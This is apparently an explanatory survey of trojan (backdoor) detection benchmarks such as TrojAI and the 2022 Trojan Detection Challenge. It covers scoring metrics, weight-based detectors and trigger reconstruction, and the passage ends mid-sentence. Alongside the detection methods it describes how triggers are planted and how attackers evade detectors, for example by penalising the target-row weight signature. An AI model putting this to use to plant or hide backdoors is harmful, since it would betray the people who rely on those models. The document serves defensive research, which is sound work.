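# Weight signatures and trigger reconstruction in trojan detection benchmarks

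## What a trojan is and how detection benchmarks work

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On all other inputs the network works as its user expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the trojan. The danger comes mostly from the supply chain, because many organisations pay others to train their models, or download finished ones, and see neither the training data nor the training. Researchers have therefore built detectors that inspect a finished network, most of which analyse its weights or reconstruct a working trigger. They test these detectors on benchmarks, which are large collections of networks for which the organisers know which ones carry a trojan.

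### A classifier with a planted patch

An attacker can plant a trojan in a network that reads handwritten digits by altering its training data. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps a small "x" in the corner of each copy, and labels every copy "7" whatever digit it shows. A network trained on the originals and the copies learns to read digits, but also to answer 7 whenever the x is present. The x is the trigger, and 7 is the target, the output that the trojan produces. A clean model comes from the same source but has no planted trojan. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built digit classifiers with triggers of this kind, and a US road-sign classifier that identified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a sticker on it.

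Two numbers describe how well the attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it classifies as the target. The ASR has to be compared with a baseline, because if a tenth of the triggered test images really are sevens, a perfect clean model that ignores the x will still show an ASR of 10%.

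The attacker needs both numbers to be high. Gu and colleagues imagine a buyer who accepts the network only if it reaches an agreed accuracy on validation data the buyer has held back. Their road-sign trojan lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1%, so the network would have passed that check. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), which describes a tool for producing trojaned models in bulk, adds a third measurement, the accuracy on clean images of the attacked classes alone. If only stop signs carried the trigger in training, the network may have become worse at recognizing stop signs without it, and an average over many kinds of sign can hide that.

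A patch attack, such as the x, overwrites a small region of the image and leaves the rest alone. The other basic image attack, the blended attack, mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. If *x* is the image, *k* the pattern and α a small number such as 0.1, each pixel of the triggered image is (1 − α)*x* + α*k*. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on face-recognition systems. Adding about 50 poisoned samples to a training set of around 600,000 gave pattern triggers an ASR above 90%, and the attacker did not need to know anything about the network or the rest of the data.

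### Presence, target and trigger

Someone who receives a suspect network may want to know whether it contains a trojan, what the trojan makes the network do, and which input triggers it.

A detector can answer one of these questions without answering the others. Suppose that the weights of trojaned digit readers differ slightly, on average, from those of clean ones. A detector that picks up this difference can report that a trojan is present without indicating that the target is 7 or that the trigger is an x. Knowing that the target is 7 does not locate the x either. A buyer who will simply reject a bad model only needs to know whether a trojan is present. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) points out that a defender who wants to block the attack, or to understand what the attacker was after, also needs the target and the trigger. Most benchmark scores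 measure only whether a detector can tell that a trojan is present, so they do not show that it has found out what the trojan does.

### TrojAI

The largest benchmark is TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced it in February 2019 and published the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. The programme assumes that an outside party has built the model and that the buyer must check it on delivery. It also assumes that the trigger is rare in normal use, since a common one would soon reveal the trojan. IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but labels anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

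In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained a set of models and split it into up to three parts. They published the training part with labels for teams to develop their detectors on, and kept the test and holdout parts on their own machines. They withheld the test models because they wanted automatic detectors, and teams with access to the models could have solved cases by hand. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software containers, which NIST ran without network access. The detector returned a number between 0 and 1 for each model, the probability that the model contained a trojan. Teams could submit about twice a day, so a team could slowly fit its detector to the test models by keeping whatever changes raised its score. A drop in score on the holdout models would expose this.

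Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, roughly half of them trojaned. By domain they divide as follows.

| Domain | Models | Task | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 6,882 | Sentiment, named entities, question answering, summaries | A character, word or phrase in the text |
| Image classification | 6,790 | Naming the main object, at first an invented traffic sign | A coloured polygon on the sign, or a filter over the whole image |
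| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | Recognising malware or botnet traffic, among other tasks | Particular values in the features of a file |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | Steering an agent through a simulated world | A cross of lava squares in the agent's view |
| Object detection | 918 | Drawing boxes around objects | A patch that makes an object's box disappear |
| Large language models | 194 | Generating text | A phrase that calls up a planted response |

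The first and simplest round, NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, consists of 1,000 labelled networks, with another 100 held back for testing. Each network classifies five kinds of invented traffic sign, pasted onto photographs of roads, with more than 99% accuracy. Half the networks have a trojan whose trigger is a single-coloured polygon with three to twelve sides on the face of the sign. The second round, NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, added whole-image colour filters as triggers and varied whether the trojan attacked one class, two, or all of them. In the third round, NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the testers also hardened the models against adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to cause a mistake. A detector can confuse an adversarial patch with a trigger, and hardening makes the two easier to distinguish.

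The testers also planted conditional triggers. Some worked only on one class of object, others only in one part of the image or only in one colour. To enforce these conditions, they trained the network on images in which the same patch, on the wrong class or in the wrong place, left the label unchanged. Anyone testing a candidate trigger on such a model has to try it on the right class and in the right place, or it will seem harmless.

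Over the years the testers cut the number of labelled models, because a real buyer would have few. In NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* round, which used the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, teams had two labelled training models, both trojaned, and 30 minutes of computing time for each of twelve hidden models.

A trojaned model had to meet minimum performance criteria to enter a round. In NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*, these were 80% accuracy overall and 95% success for the trigger. For a question-answering round in 2023, models needed an F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the right one, above 0.75 on both clean and triggered questions. In the language-model round of April 2024, models had to have an ASR above 0.95 for every trigger and score more than 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores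 0.25. Reese and colleagues say that the testers trained 209 models for that round, and at most 24 went into it. Across the programme, 28,235 models were left over, more than the number of official ones. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the catalogue entry for this collection, some were surplus and others had missed the criteria for accuracy or ASR. A TrojAI score is therefore evidence about trojans that fire reliably inside models that otherwise work well. An attacker who can show the trigger many times might accept a much lower success rate.

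Some of the labels are also wrong. Because of a software bug, two of the 100 test models in the first round counted as poisoned although they had no trigger, so the scoring marked correct answers on them as errors. For the sentiment round of March 2021, NIST lists 47 of the 504 test models as contaminated, meaning that models meant to be clean had acquired a trigger, and recommends using the following round's data instead.

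### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2022

TrojAI's detection rounds required entrants only to detect whether a network contained a trojan. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, had separate tracks for identifying the trojan's target and its trigger. It also let entrants take the attacker's role. The organisers, Mazeika and colleagues, trained 8,000 networks for four of the five tracks.

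| Track | What entrants received | What they had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan detection | 3,000 networks, a third each for training, validation and test; half trojaned | A trojan score for each test network |
| Target label prediction | 2,000 networks (500 training, 500 validation, 1,000 test), all trojaned | The target of each trojan |
| Trigger synthesis | 2,000 networks in the same split, all trojaned with patches | A mask giving the patch's place and shape |
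| Evasive trojans | 200 clean digit classifiers and 200 specifications, each naming a trigger and a target | 200 trojaned networks that baseline detectors fail to pick out |
| Final round | 1,000 digit classifiers, half trojaned by a leading method from the evasive track | A trojan score for each network |

The networks in the first three tracks were divided equally among four standard image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 10 and in 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The triggers were random noise, either in a rectangular patch or blended over the whole image, and each trojan sent every triggered image to one randomly chosen target. To make these trojans hard to find, the organisers started each trojaned network from the weights of a clean one, penalised it for differing from clean networks, and trained it to respond to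 the exact trigger but not to similar patterns.

Entrants in the trigger synthesis track had to identify the patch's location and shape, but not its colours, so even a perfect answer would not have let anyone set off the trojan.

Entrants in the evasive track could train their networks however they liked, provided that the trojans worked. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the 200 submitted networks had to have an average attack success rate (ASR) of at least 97%, so a few could fall below that. For the final round, the organisers announced that they would supply no training data and that entrants should run their existing detectors unchanged.

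Unlike TrojAI, the Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants the test networks, so they could study them directly. Entrants ran their own detectors and uploaded only the predictions. To limit tuning, the challenge's *FAQ* allowed five submissions in total on each test set. The rules also barred entrants from training extra trojaned networks for the detection, target and trigger tracks, because this would have favoured teams with more computing power. To enforce this ban, the organisers relied on entrants' honesty and a check of the winners' code.

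### How the scores work

Both benchmarks score the detection of a trojan's presence with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives two trojaned models 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.5 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than both clean scores, while the 0.4 is higher than 0.1 but lower than 0.5. Three of the four pairs of a trojaned and a clean model are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. In the evasive track, the attacker wanted a low AUROC, and the organisers used the highest value that any of their baseline detectors reached.

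AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient for a contest, but a user still has to decide at which score to reject a model. AUROC also doesn't account for how common trojans are. If a detector flags 90% of trojaned models and 5% of clean ones at some threshold, about 95% of its alarms are correct on a benchmark where half the models are trojaned, but fewer than 2% are correct in a public library where one model in a thousand is trojaned.

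Accuracy is enough to score target prediction. For the trigger mask, the 2022 organisers used intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the guess and the true patch divided by the total area they cover. A guess that is nearly in the right place can still have a low IoU. For example, if the true patch is 4 by 4 pixels and the guess is the same size but two pixels too far to the right, the two squares share 8 pixels and together cover 16 + 16 − 8 = 24, so the IoU is one third. If the guess is also two pixels too low, the shared area falls to 4 pixels and the IoU to one seventh.

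TrojAI's main score for trojan presence was initially cross-entropy, which treats the detector's output *p* as the probability that a model is trojaned. The penalty is −ln *p* when the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean, averaged over all models. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.693. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) gives the pass mark for the first round as half of that, 0.3465. The four scores in the AUROC example have a cross-entropy of 0.455 and would have failed. If the detector halves all four, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but the cross-entropy rises to 0.687, only slightly better than always answering 0.5.

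Cross-entropy adds a penalty for confident errors. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned, the loss is 2.3. At 0.99 the loss is 4.6, and at 1.0 it is infinite, so one such answer makes the average loss infinite however many other answers are correct. Teams soon learned to clip their outputs away from 0 and 1. Reese and colleagues report that early detectors often classified models correctly at a threshold of 0.5 but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and that teams spent considerable time on calibration to improve their scores. The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure, so the headline scores of early and late rounds are not on the same scale.

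## Classifying models from their weights

A trained network's weights are stored in tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Planting a trojan changes some of these numbers, and weight analysis looks for the change without running the network. It needs no images or text and no guess about the trigger, and it is usually fast. However, most of these detectors have to be trained on labelled models, and they return only the probability that a trojan is present, not its target or trigger. The simplest detector, which tests only the last layer, can work without labelled models and also indicates a target.

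### The target's row in the final layer

The last layer of a classifier turns a list of features, *z*, into one score per class. In most image classifiers the features are never negative, because the previous layer ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network scores class *i* by multiplying each feature by the matching weight in that class's row of weights, *W*ᵢ, and adding up the products. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) argued that a trojan leaves the target class's row with unusually positive weights.

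Their argument follows training step by step. After each example, gradient descent adds η(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)*z* to row *i*, where η is the step size, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the example has the label *i* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the probability the network gave class *i*. The difference *y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ is positive only for the row of the labelled class. Training therefore adds multiples of the features of class *i*'s examples to row *i* and subtracts multiples of the features of all other examples.

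In the digit reader with the x in the corner, a 3 stamped with the x has the label 7. If the network gives 3 a probability of 0.90 and 7 a probability of 0.02, the row for 7 gains 0.98η*z* and the row for 3 loses 0.90η*z*. Because the x covers only a corner, *z* still contains most of the features of a 3. Stamped 0s, 1s and 2s also add their features to the row for 7, so that row gains features from every digit, while each of the other rows gains features only from its own digit. Since no feature is negative, the average weight should be higher in the row for 7 than in the others.

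This argument is heuristic because unstamped 3s still push the row for 7 down whenever the network gives 7 some probability, and the derivation does not guarantee that the gains outweigh these losses. The argument also assumes that the trigger works on every class. If the x worked only on 3s, the row for 7 would gain the features of one extra class instead of nine.

To decide whether one row stands out, Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q-test, a test from 1950 for a single outlier in a small sample. They average the weights in each row, sort the averages, and compute

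*Q* = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

In an invented network with ten classes, nine rows have sums ranging from 1.0 to 1.5, and the tenth has a sum of 4.0. (Sums give the same *Q* as averages because all rows have the same length.) Then *Q* = (4.0 − 1.5)/(4.0 − 1.0) = 2.5/3.0 = 0.83. For ten values, the critical value is 0.412 at 90% confidence and 0.568 at 99%, so the network fails the test at both levels, and the tenth class is the suspected target. If the tenth sum were 1.8, *Q* would be 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the network would pass.

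The formula fails in two cases. In a network with two classes, such as a positive/negative sentiment classifier, the second largest value is also the smallest, so *Q* is always 1. And if the ten-class network had a second trojan whose target row summed to 3.8, *Q* would drop to 0.2/3.0 = 0.07, because the two outliers would be close to each other.

The critical values also assume normally distributed data, and row averages may not be normally distributed. A defender with labelled models can instead set the threshold by experiment, as Fields and colleagues did on 174 trojaned and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones, which are the rates given in the paper's introduction. The paper is inconsistent about whole-image colour filters. The text reports 2% missed at a false-alarm rate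 of 9%, but in the table of error rates, 9% false alarms go with 16% missed, and reducing misses to 5% raises false alarms to 45%. If the table is right, the test is much weaker on filters, as one would expect from the argument, because a filter changes the whole image and leaves fewer of the original features intact.

A poisoned training set contains extra examples of the target class, so the target row might stand out just because the class is large. Fields and colleagues checked this with the German traffic-sign data, where class sizes differ greatly. They trained one network with a class of 210 training images as the target and another with a class of 2,250. The target row was an outlier in both, while two clean networks trained under the same conditions had no outlier. In a larger set of 20 clean traffic-sign networks and 40 trojaned with patches from 2 × 2 to 12 × 12 pixels, *Q* separated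 the two groups completely.

They also tried the Q-test on TrojanNN, an attack that starts from a finished network, designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons, and retrains only the later layers. The target row stood out in two face-recognition and two speech-recognition networks, but not in one that estimated age. Comparison with a clean version of the age network showed that the trojan had raised the target row, but the row had started so low that it ended up among the others. The Q-test could not detect this rise because it uses only the suspect network.

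An attacker who knows about the test can defeat it. Fields and colleagues removed the outlier by adding a penalty to the training loss that grew with the gap between the target row's average and the average of all the weights. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. They note that the penalty creates a new signature, a block of weights in the target row that all have the same small negative value. But a defender has to know to look for that block, and can notice the drop in accuracy only by knowing what accuracy is achievable on the task.

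### Layer statistics and an ordinary classifier

The Q-test uses one number per class from one layer. A defender with labelled models can compute many numbers for every layer and train a standard classifier on them. A TrojAI team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) did this, computing the numbers either for each layer as a whole or for each channel within it. The features included the weights' minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are).

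The team added measures that treat a layer as a matrix. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the matrix's overall size. Its singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4, while the values 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 12/9 = 1.33. A trojan could plausibly lower the stable rank, since a layer that has to react strongly to a small patch may need to amplify one direction far more than the rest.

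The ICSI team fed these features to classifiers such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, both of which combine many decision trees. The results for seven consecutive TrojAI rounds were as follows.

| Round | Task | AUROC | Cross-entropy | Time for all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
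| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Five of the seven scores are 0.95 or higher, on tasks that have almost nothing in common. The features contain no information about images, text or files, so the team could use the method across domains. In round 18, however, the cross-entropy is worse than the 0.693 of a detector that always outputs 0.5. The team's detector ranked the models better than chance, but for some of them it assigned a high probability to the wrong class. Round 13 has a long running time because the method computes singular values and eigenvalues for a large number of tensors.

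Which layer a statistic comes from seems to matter. A team from SRI International built detectors on histograms of weights and eigenvalues but treated the layers as interchangeable, hoping the detectors would work on unfamiliar architectures. The detectors had an AUROC of 0.98 in a reinforcement-learning round, but only 0.68 in the image-classification round of September 2022, where other weight classifiers were close to perfect. The team suspected that the low score came partly from treating the layers as interchangeable and partly from the coarseness of the histograms.

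### Classifying a model by its answers

A meta-classifier, which classifies whole models, can also work from a model's outputs. Mazeika and colleagues name two detectors that do this, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) and Universal Litmus Patterns. Both learn a small set of query images and a small classifier. With ten queries and models that recognize digits, each model returns ten scores per query, and the classifier takes these 100 numbers as its input. During training, gradient descent adjusts both the classifier and the pixels of the queries, so that trojaned and clean models come to respond differently to them. To check a new model, the defender runs it on the ten images and passes its outputs to the classifier.

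The finished queries must produce a different response in trojaned models than in clean ones, but they need not resemble a trigger or anything else recognisable. A trojan that fires only on its exact trigger may never react to them. The organisers of the 2022 challenge trained their trojans to be that specific, and MNTD reached an AUROC of only 63.4% in the Detection Track.

Classifying models by their gradients falls between reading their weights and querying them. The SRI team ran models on inputs with triggers added, computed how the weights would change in response, and made histograms from these gradients instead of the weights. This raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.90 in the September 2022 round. It did not help in the harder object-detection round that followed (AUROC 0.51), perhaps because the added triggers did not activate the planted trojans.

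### A linear classifier on the weights themselves

Summary statistics reduce each layer to a few numbers and may lose the information needed to detect a trojan. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the individual weights as features and tested whether a linear classifier could separate trojaned models from clean ones.

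The method works on one architecture at a time, because each position in the list of weights has to correspond to the same parameter in every model. It must also exclude tensors whose sizes differ between models. These can include the final layer, whose size depends on the number of classes, so the method can work without the layer that the Q-test relies on.

The next step is to subtract the weights of a reference model. In most TrojAI rounds on images and language, the testers had fine-tuned all models of one architecture from the same public pretrained network. Subtracting the pretrained network's weights *R* from a model's weights *T* gives the change made by fine-tuning, *T* − *R*. Subtraction alone does not help a linear classifier, because the classifier computes *w*·*T* + *b*, with one coefficient in *w* for each weight, and replacing *T* with *T* − *R* only shifts the constant *b*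 by *w*·*R*.

Subtracting the pretrained weights becomes useful when combined with normalisation, which divides each tensor by the standard deviation of its entries. The standard deviation of the raw weights mostly reflects the pretrained network, but after subtraction it reflects the size of the change. Dividing by it then puts slightly and heavily altered models on the same scale, so the classifier can use the pattern of the change.

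Far too many weights still remain, often tens or hundreds of millions. Huster and colleagues first select tensors by training a small classifier on each one, testing it on held-out labelled models, and keeping the 25 tensors with the highest average AUROC. Without this step, a table of word embeddings with 20 million entries could crowd out a normalisation layer with 64, even if the 64 were more informative. They then rank the individual weights by how well each one alone separates the labelled models, and keep the best 1,000. A weight with an AUROC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, so they rank by distance from 0.5.

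Selecting the best of so many candidates is risky when there are few models. Suppose ten million weights carry no information, and a defender has 20 trojaned and 20 clean models. Chance alone would give the best 1,000 weights an AUROC of about 0.86 or higher (or 0.14 or lower) on those 40 models. With 100 models of each kind, that 0.86 would drop to about 0.66, and informative weights would stand out more easily. This helps explain why the method needs so many labelled models.

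The last step is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the 1,000 selected features into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*v* + *b*)), where *v* is the list of features, *w* is the list of their coefficients and *b* is a constant. Huster and colleagues tuned the one remaining setting, the strength of the penalty on large coefficients, by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the training models.

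They submitted several versions to the TrojAI leaderboard. The table gives AUROC and cross-entropy for the full method, the method without reference subtraction, a version that sorts the weights within each tensor, and the best competing entry in each round.

| Round | Task | Labelled models | Full method | No reference | Sorted | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 / 0.26 | 0.90 / 0.38 | 0.96 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.17 |
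| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.97 / 0.23 | 0.99 / 0.14 | 0.96 / 0.29 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 / 1.14 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.53 / 0.83 | 0.93 / 0.28 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.57 | 0.99 / 0.34 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.69 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.06 |

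The full method matches or beats its competitors' best AUROC in three of the six rounds, although many competitors had tailored their detectors to a single round. It fails outright only in round 13, where the test models came from a different distribution than the training models. Its probabilities are less reliable than its rankings. In round 16 it has an AUROC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy is no better than if it always output 0.5. Subtracting the reference clearly helps in rounds 10 and 15 but makes no difference in the reinforcement-learning rounds, whose models started from random weights and had no common reference.

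### The arbitrary order of hidden units

Random starting weights also make it harder for a classifier to compare models position by position. For example, a hidden layer might have two units, one with incoming weights 0.2 and −0.5 and the other with 0.9 and 0.1. If someone swaps the units, along with their outgoing connections, the network computes the same function, but its list of weights changes from (0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, −0.5). A layer with ten units has over 3.6 million possible orderings, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them, so the weight in position 17 can play a different role in each model. An attacker could also shuffle the units without affecting the trojan.

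Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the entries of each tensor from smallest to largest. Both lists above become (−0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9). Sorting removes the information about which unit a weight belongs to, but position 17 now holds the seventeenth smallest weight in the tensor for every model. The sorted list describes the distribution of the weights in great detail, so this version of the method is similar to the ICSI team's layer statistics. More elaborate remedies, such as matching the units of different models before comparing them, did not reliably do better.

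The two versions were compared on networks from the 2022 challenge, which were not derived from a common pretrained model, and on the fine-tuned networks from TrojAI's round 11.

| Networks | Architecture | AUROC unsorted | AUROC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge, MNIST | Convolutional | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge, CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
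| 2022 challenge, GTSRB | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11 | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI round 11 | ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11 | Vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The challenge scores come from repeated trials on a held-out tenth of the labelled networks, because the labels of the official test set are not public. Sorting makes the classifier effective on MNIST and GTSRB, where it had performed close to chance. It worsens performance on the fine-tuned networks, presumably because it discards the order their units kept from the pretrained network.

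Models trained from random weights do not always need sorting. The unsorted method scored 1.00 and 0.89 on the reinforcement-learning models in rounds 14 and 16, which also started from random weights, and 1.00 on the CIFAR-100 networks. A position-by-position classifier can succeed if trojaned models differ from clean ones in a way that does not depend on the order of the units, for example if all the weights in a layer are slightly smaller.

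The number of labelled models is a harder limit. On the challenge networks, Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needs about 50. TrojAI's round 9 supplied 210 language models, but these covered nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Adding the released test models made the training set about four times as large, but the average AUROC was still only 0.77. On small networks that Huster and colleagues trained themselves on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs, sorting raised the AUROC above 0.95 with just 20 training models, and the classifier still worked when the test models had a different trigger. The method was unusable in the language-model round that supplied only two labelled models.

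### The 2022 Detection Track

The best-known success of weight analysis came in the Detection Track of the 2022 challenge. The organisers designed the track's trojans to be hard to find, and three established baseline detectors, MNTD, Neural Cleanse and ABS, did badly. Neural Cleanse and ABS search for a trigger by optimisation.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exness (winner) | 99.98% |
| QCRI | 99.96% |
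| HRI | 99.5% |
| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 73.7% |
| MNTD (baseline) | 63.4% |
| ABS (baseline) | 62.9% |

The winning team, Exness, reached an AUROC of 99.98% on a test set of 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks. This means that its method gave the trojaned network the higher score in all but about 50 of the 250,000 possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the team computed simple summary statistics of the weights in each layer, joined them into one list per network, and trained simple regression models on the lists. The organisers had not expected this to work, since a network has far more weights than an image has pixels. They took the result as a sign that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights.

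The winning score may not come from layer statistics alone. Mazeika and colleagues credit the statistics with strong results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but do not mention the traffic-sign networks, which made up a quarter of the test set. They also say that Exness used trigger inversion as part of its approach and most winning teams treated the four image datasets differently.

The baselines may also have been weaker than the original detectors. In *Primary Round Concluded*, a co-organiser posting as mmazeika (2022) explained that the organisers had rewritten Neural Cleanse for a different software library and adapted ABS to the challenge's architectures, and had not yet asked the original authors to check either version. Even so, a gap of 26 percentage points is too wide for coding errors to be the most likely explanation. The same pattern appeared in the final round, which used trojans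 from the evasive track. MNTD scored 49.8% there, while a team from Indiana University Bloomington reached 100% with a neural network that took the weights as its input.

### What the classifiers pick up

A high AUROC means that the trojaned and clean models in a collection differ, but the trojan may not be the cause. Huster and colleagues tested one popular explanation, that a trojaned network needs larger weights to react to a small trigger. They computed the average Frobenius norm of each ResNet classifier in TrojAI's round 11 and found that the values for trojaned and clean models overlapped almost completely. A detector based on the average was right half the time, no better than guessing.

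They then gave a random forest the norm of every tensor separately, and it classified 64% of held-out models correctly, so the norms do contain some information. An average would miss it if, for example, trojans raised the norm of one layer and lowered that of another. Huster and colleagues could not say why the norms would differ this way, and the linear classifier's 0.99 in the same round is also unexplained.

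High scores in the 2022 challenge may not come from detecting the trojans themselves. The organisers made each trojaned network by training a clean one further, under penalties that kept it close to clean networks. If the clean networks in the collection had no further training, the two groups differ in at least the trojan, the additional training, and the penalties. A classifier that detected any one of these would score close to 100%.

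Further training can change layer statistics without any trojan, for example by slightly shrinking all of a layer's weights. Such a uniform shift would also explain why the unsorted classifier separated the CIFAR-100 networks. Neither the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page nor the challenge paper by Mazeika and colleagues states whether the clean networks received matching extra training, so the 99.98% is weak evidence about how visible trojans themselves are.

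The training penalties may also have made trojaned networks easier to detect from their weights. *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* describes the organisers' training method. According to a summary in a Chinese blog post, *论文阅读笔记* ("paper reading notes"), they trained a fresh set of clean networks as starting points, then found that the penalty meant to make trojaned networks resemble clean ones moved the weights of different networks in a coordinated way. Logistic regression on summary statistics of the weights easily detected this. To counter it, the organisers added a penalty that pushed each network in its own random direction. The blog post also relays a reviewer's complaint that this detector had more trouble with ordinary trojans than with the supposedly evasive ones. If that is right, the winners may have partly detected the effects of the penalty meant to hide the trojans.

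An experiment could separate these explanations by training clean networks further for the same number of steps, with the same penalties and stamped images but with the correct labels. If a classifier could still distinguish the trojaned networks from these, it would be detecting something about the trojan. Contestants could not run this experiment for their entries because the rules did not let them add their own networks to the data.

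Other results suggest that additional training does not fully explain the differences between trojaned and clean weights. Huster and colleagues trained all their Fashion-MNIST networks, both trojaned and clean, from random weights, and the sorted classifier separated the two kinds with few training models. In TrojAI's image and language rounds, both kinds were fine-tuned from the same pretrained networks. In both cases, the trojaned models had no training phase that the clean ones lacked, although they may have trained for longer or on more data.

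A buyer needs a detector that can tell trojans from harmless fine-tuning, which is so common that a detector reacting to any additional training would flag a large share of the models in any public library. MIST, the method in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026), starts from a version of the model known to be clean and compares a suspect update with the changes that benign fine-tuning produces. The evaluation covers eight attacks and four datasets, but only a small number of successive benign updates. After many such updates, the defender may have to measure the normal range of change again. The method also requires a clean earlier version, which someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger does not have.

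## Reconstructing the trigger by optimisation

A weight classifier only estimates the probability that a model has a trojan, while trigger inversion can also show what the trojan does. The defender picks a suspected target and uses gradient descent to search for an input pattern that makes the model produce it. If a small pattern sends almost every input to that target, the model probably has a trojan, and the defender has also found its target and a working trigger. The search needs the model and some clean inputs, but not a large collection of labelled models. Teams often still use labelled models to set the final threshold. Trigger inversion takes far more computing time than classifying the weights.

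### The smallest patch for each label

Most inversion methods are variations on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which compares how much of an image has to change to reach each label. Making a clean digit reader label every image as a 7 takes a large patch, because the patch has to outweigh the strokes of whatever digit is there. In a reader with a planted x, the x alone is enough, so the smallest patch that leads to 7 is no larger than the x. The smallest patches for the other nine digits should be much larger.

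The search adjusts two arrays. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the image at that pixel. Each pixel of the stamped image is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ.

A patch has *m* = 1 inside its outline and *m* = 0 elsewhere. Allowing values in between makes the mask something that gradient descent can change in small steps. For a suspected target *t*, the search minimises

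Σ ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|,

where the sum runs over the clean images, *f* is the network, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives *t* a high probability. The mask size |*m*| is the sum of the mask's entries, so a solid patch of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16. The weight λ sets how much a small mask counts relative to a successful one. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of the clean images to *t*.

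The defender runs this search once for every label and then checks whether one of the masks is abnormally small. The check uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. For normally distributed values, 1.4826 × MAD equals the standard deviation, so the anomaly index

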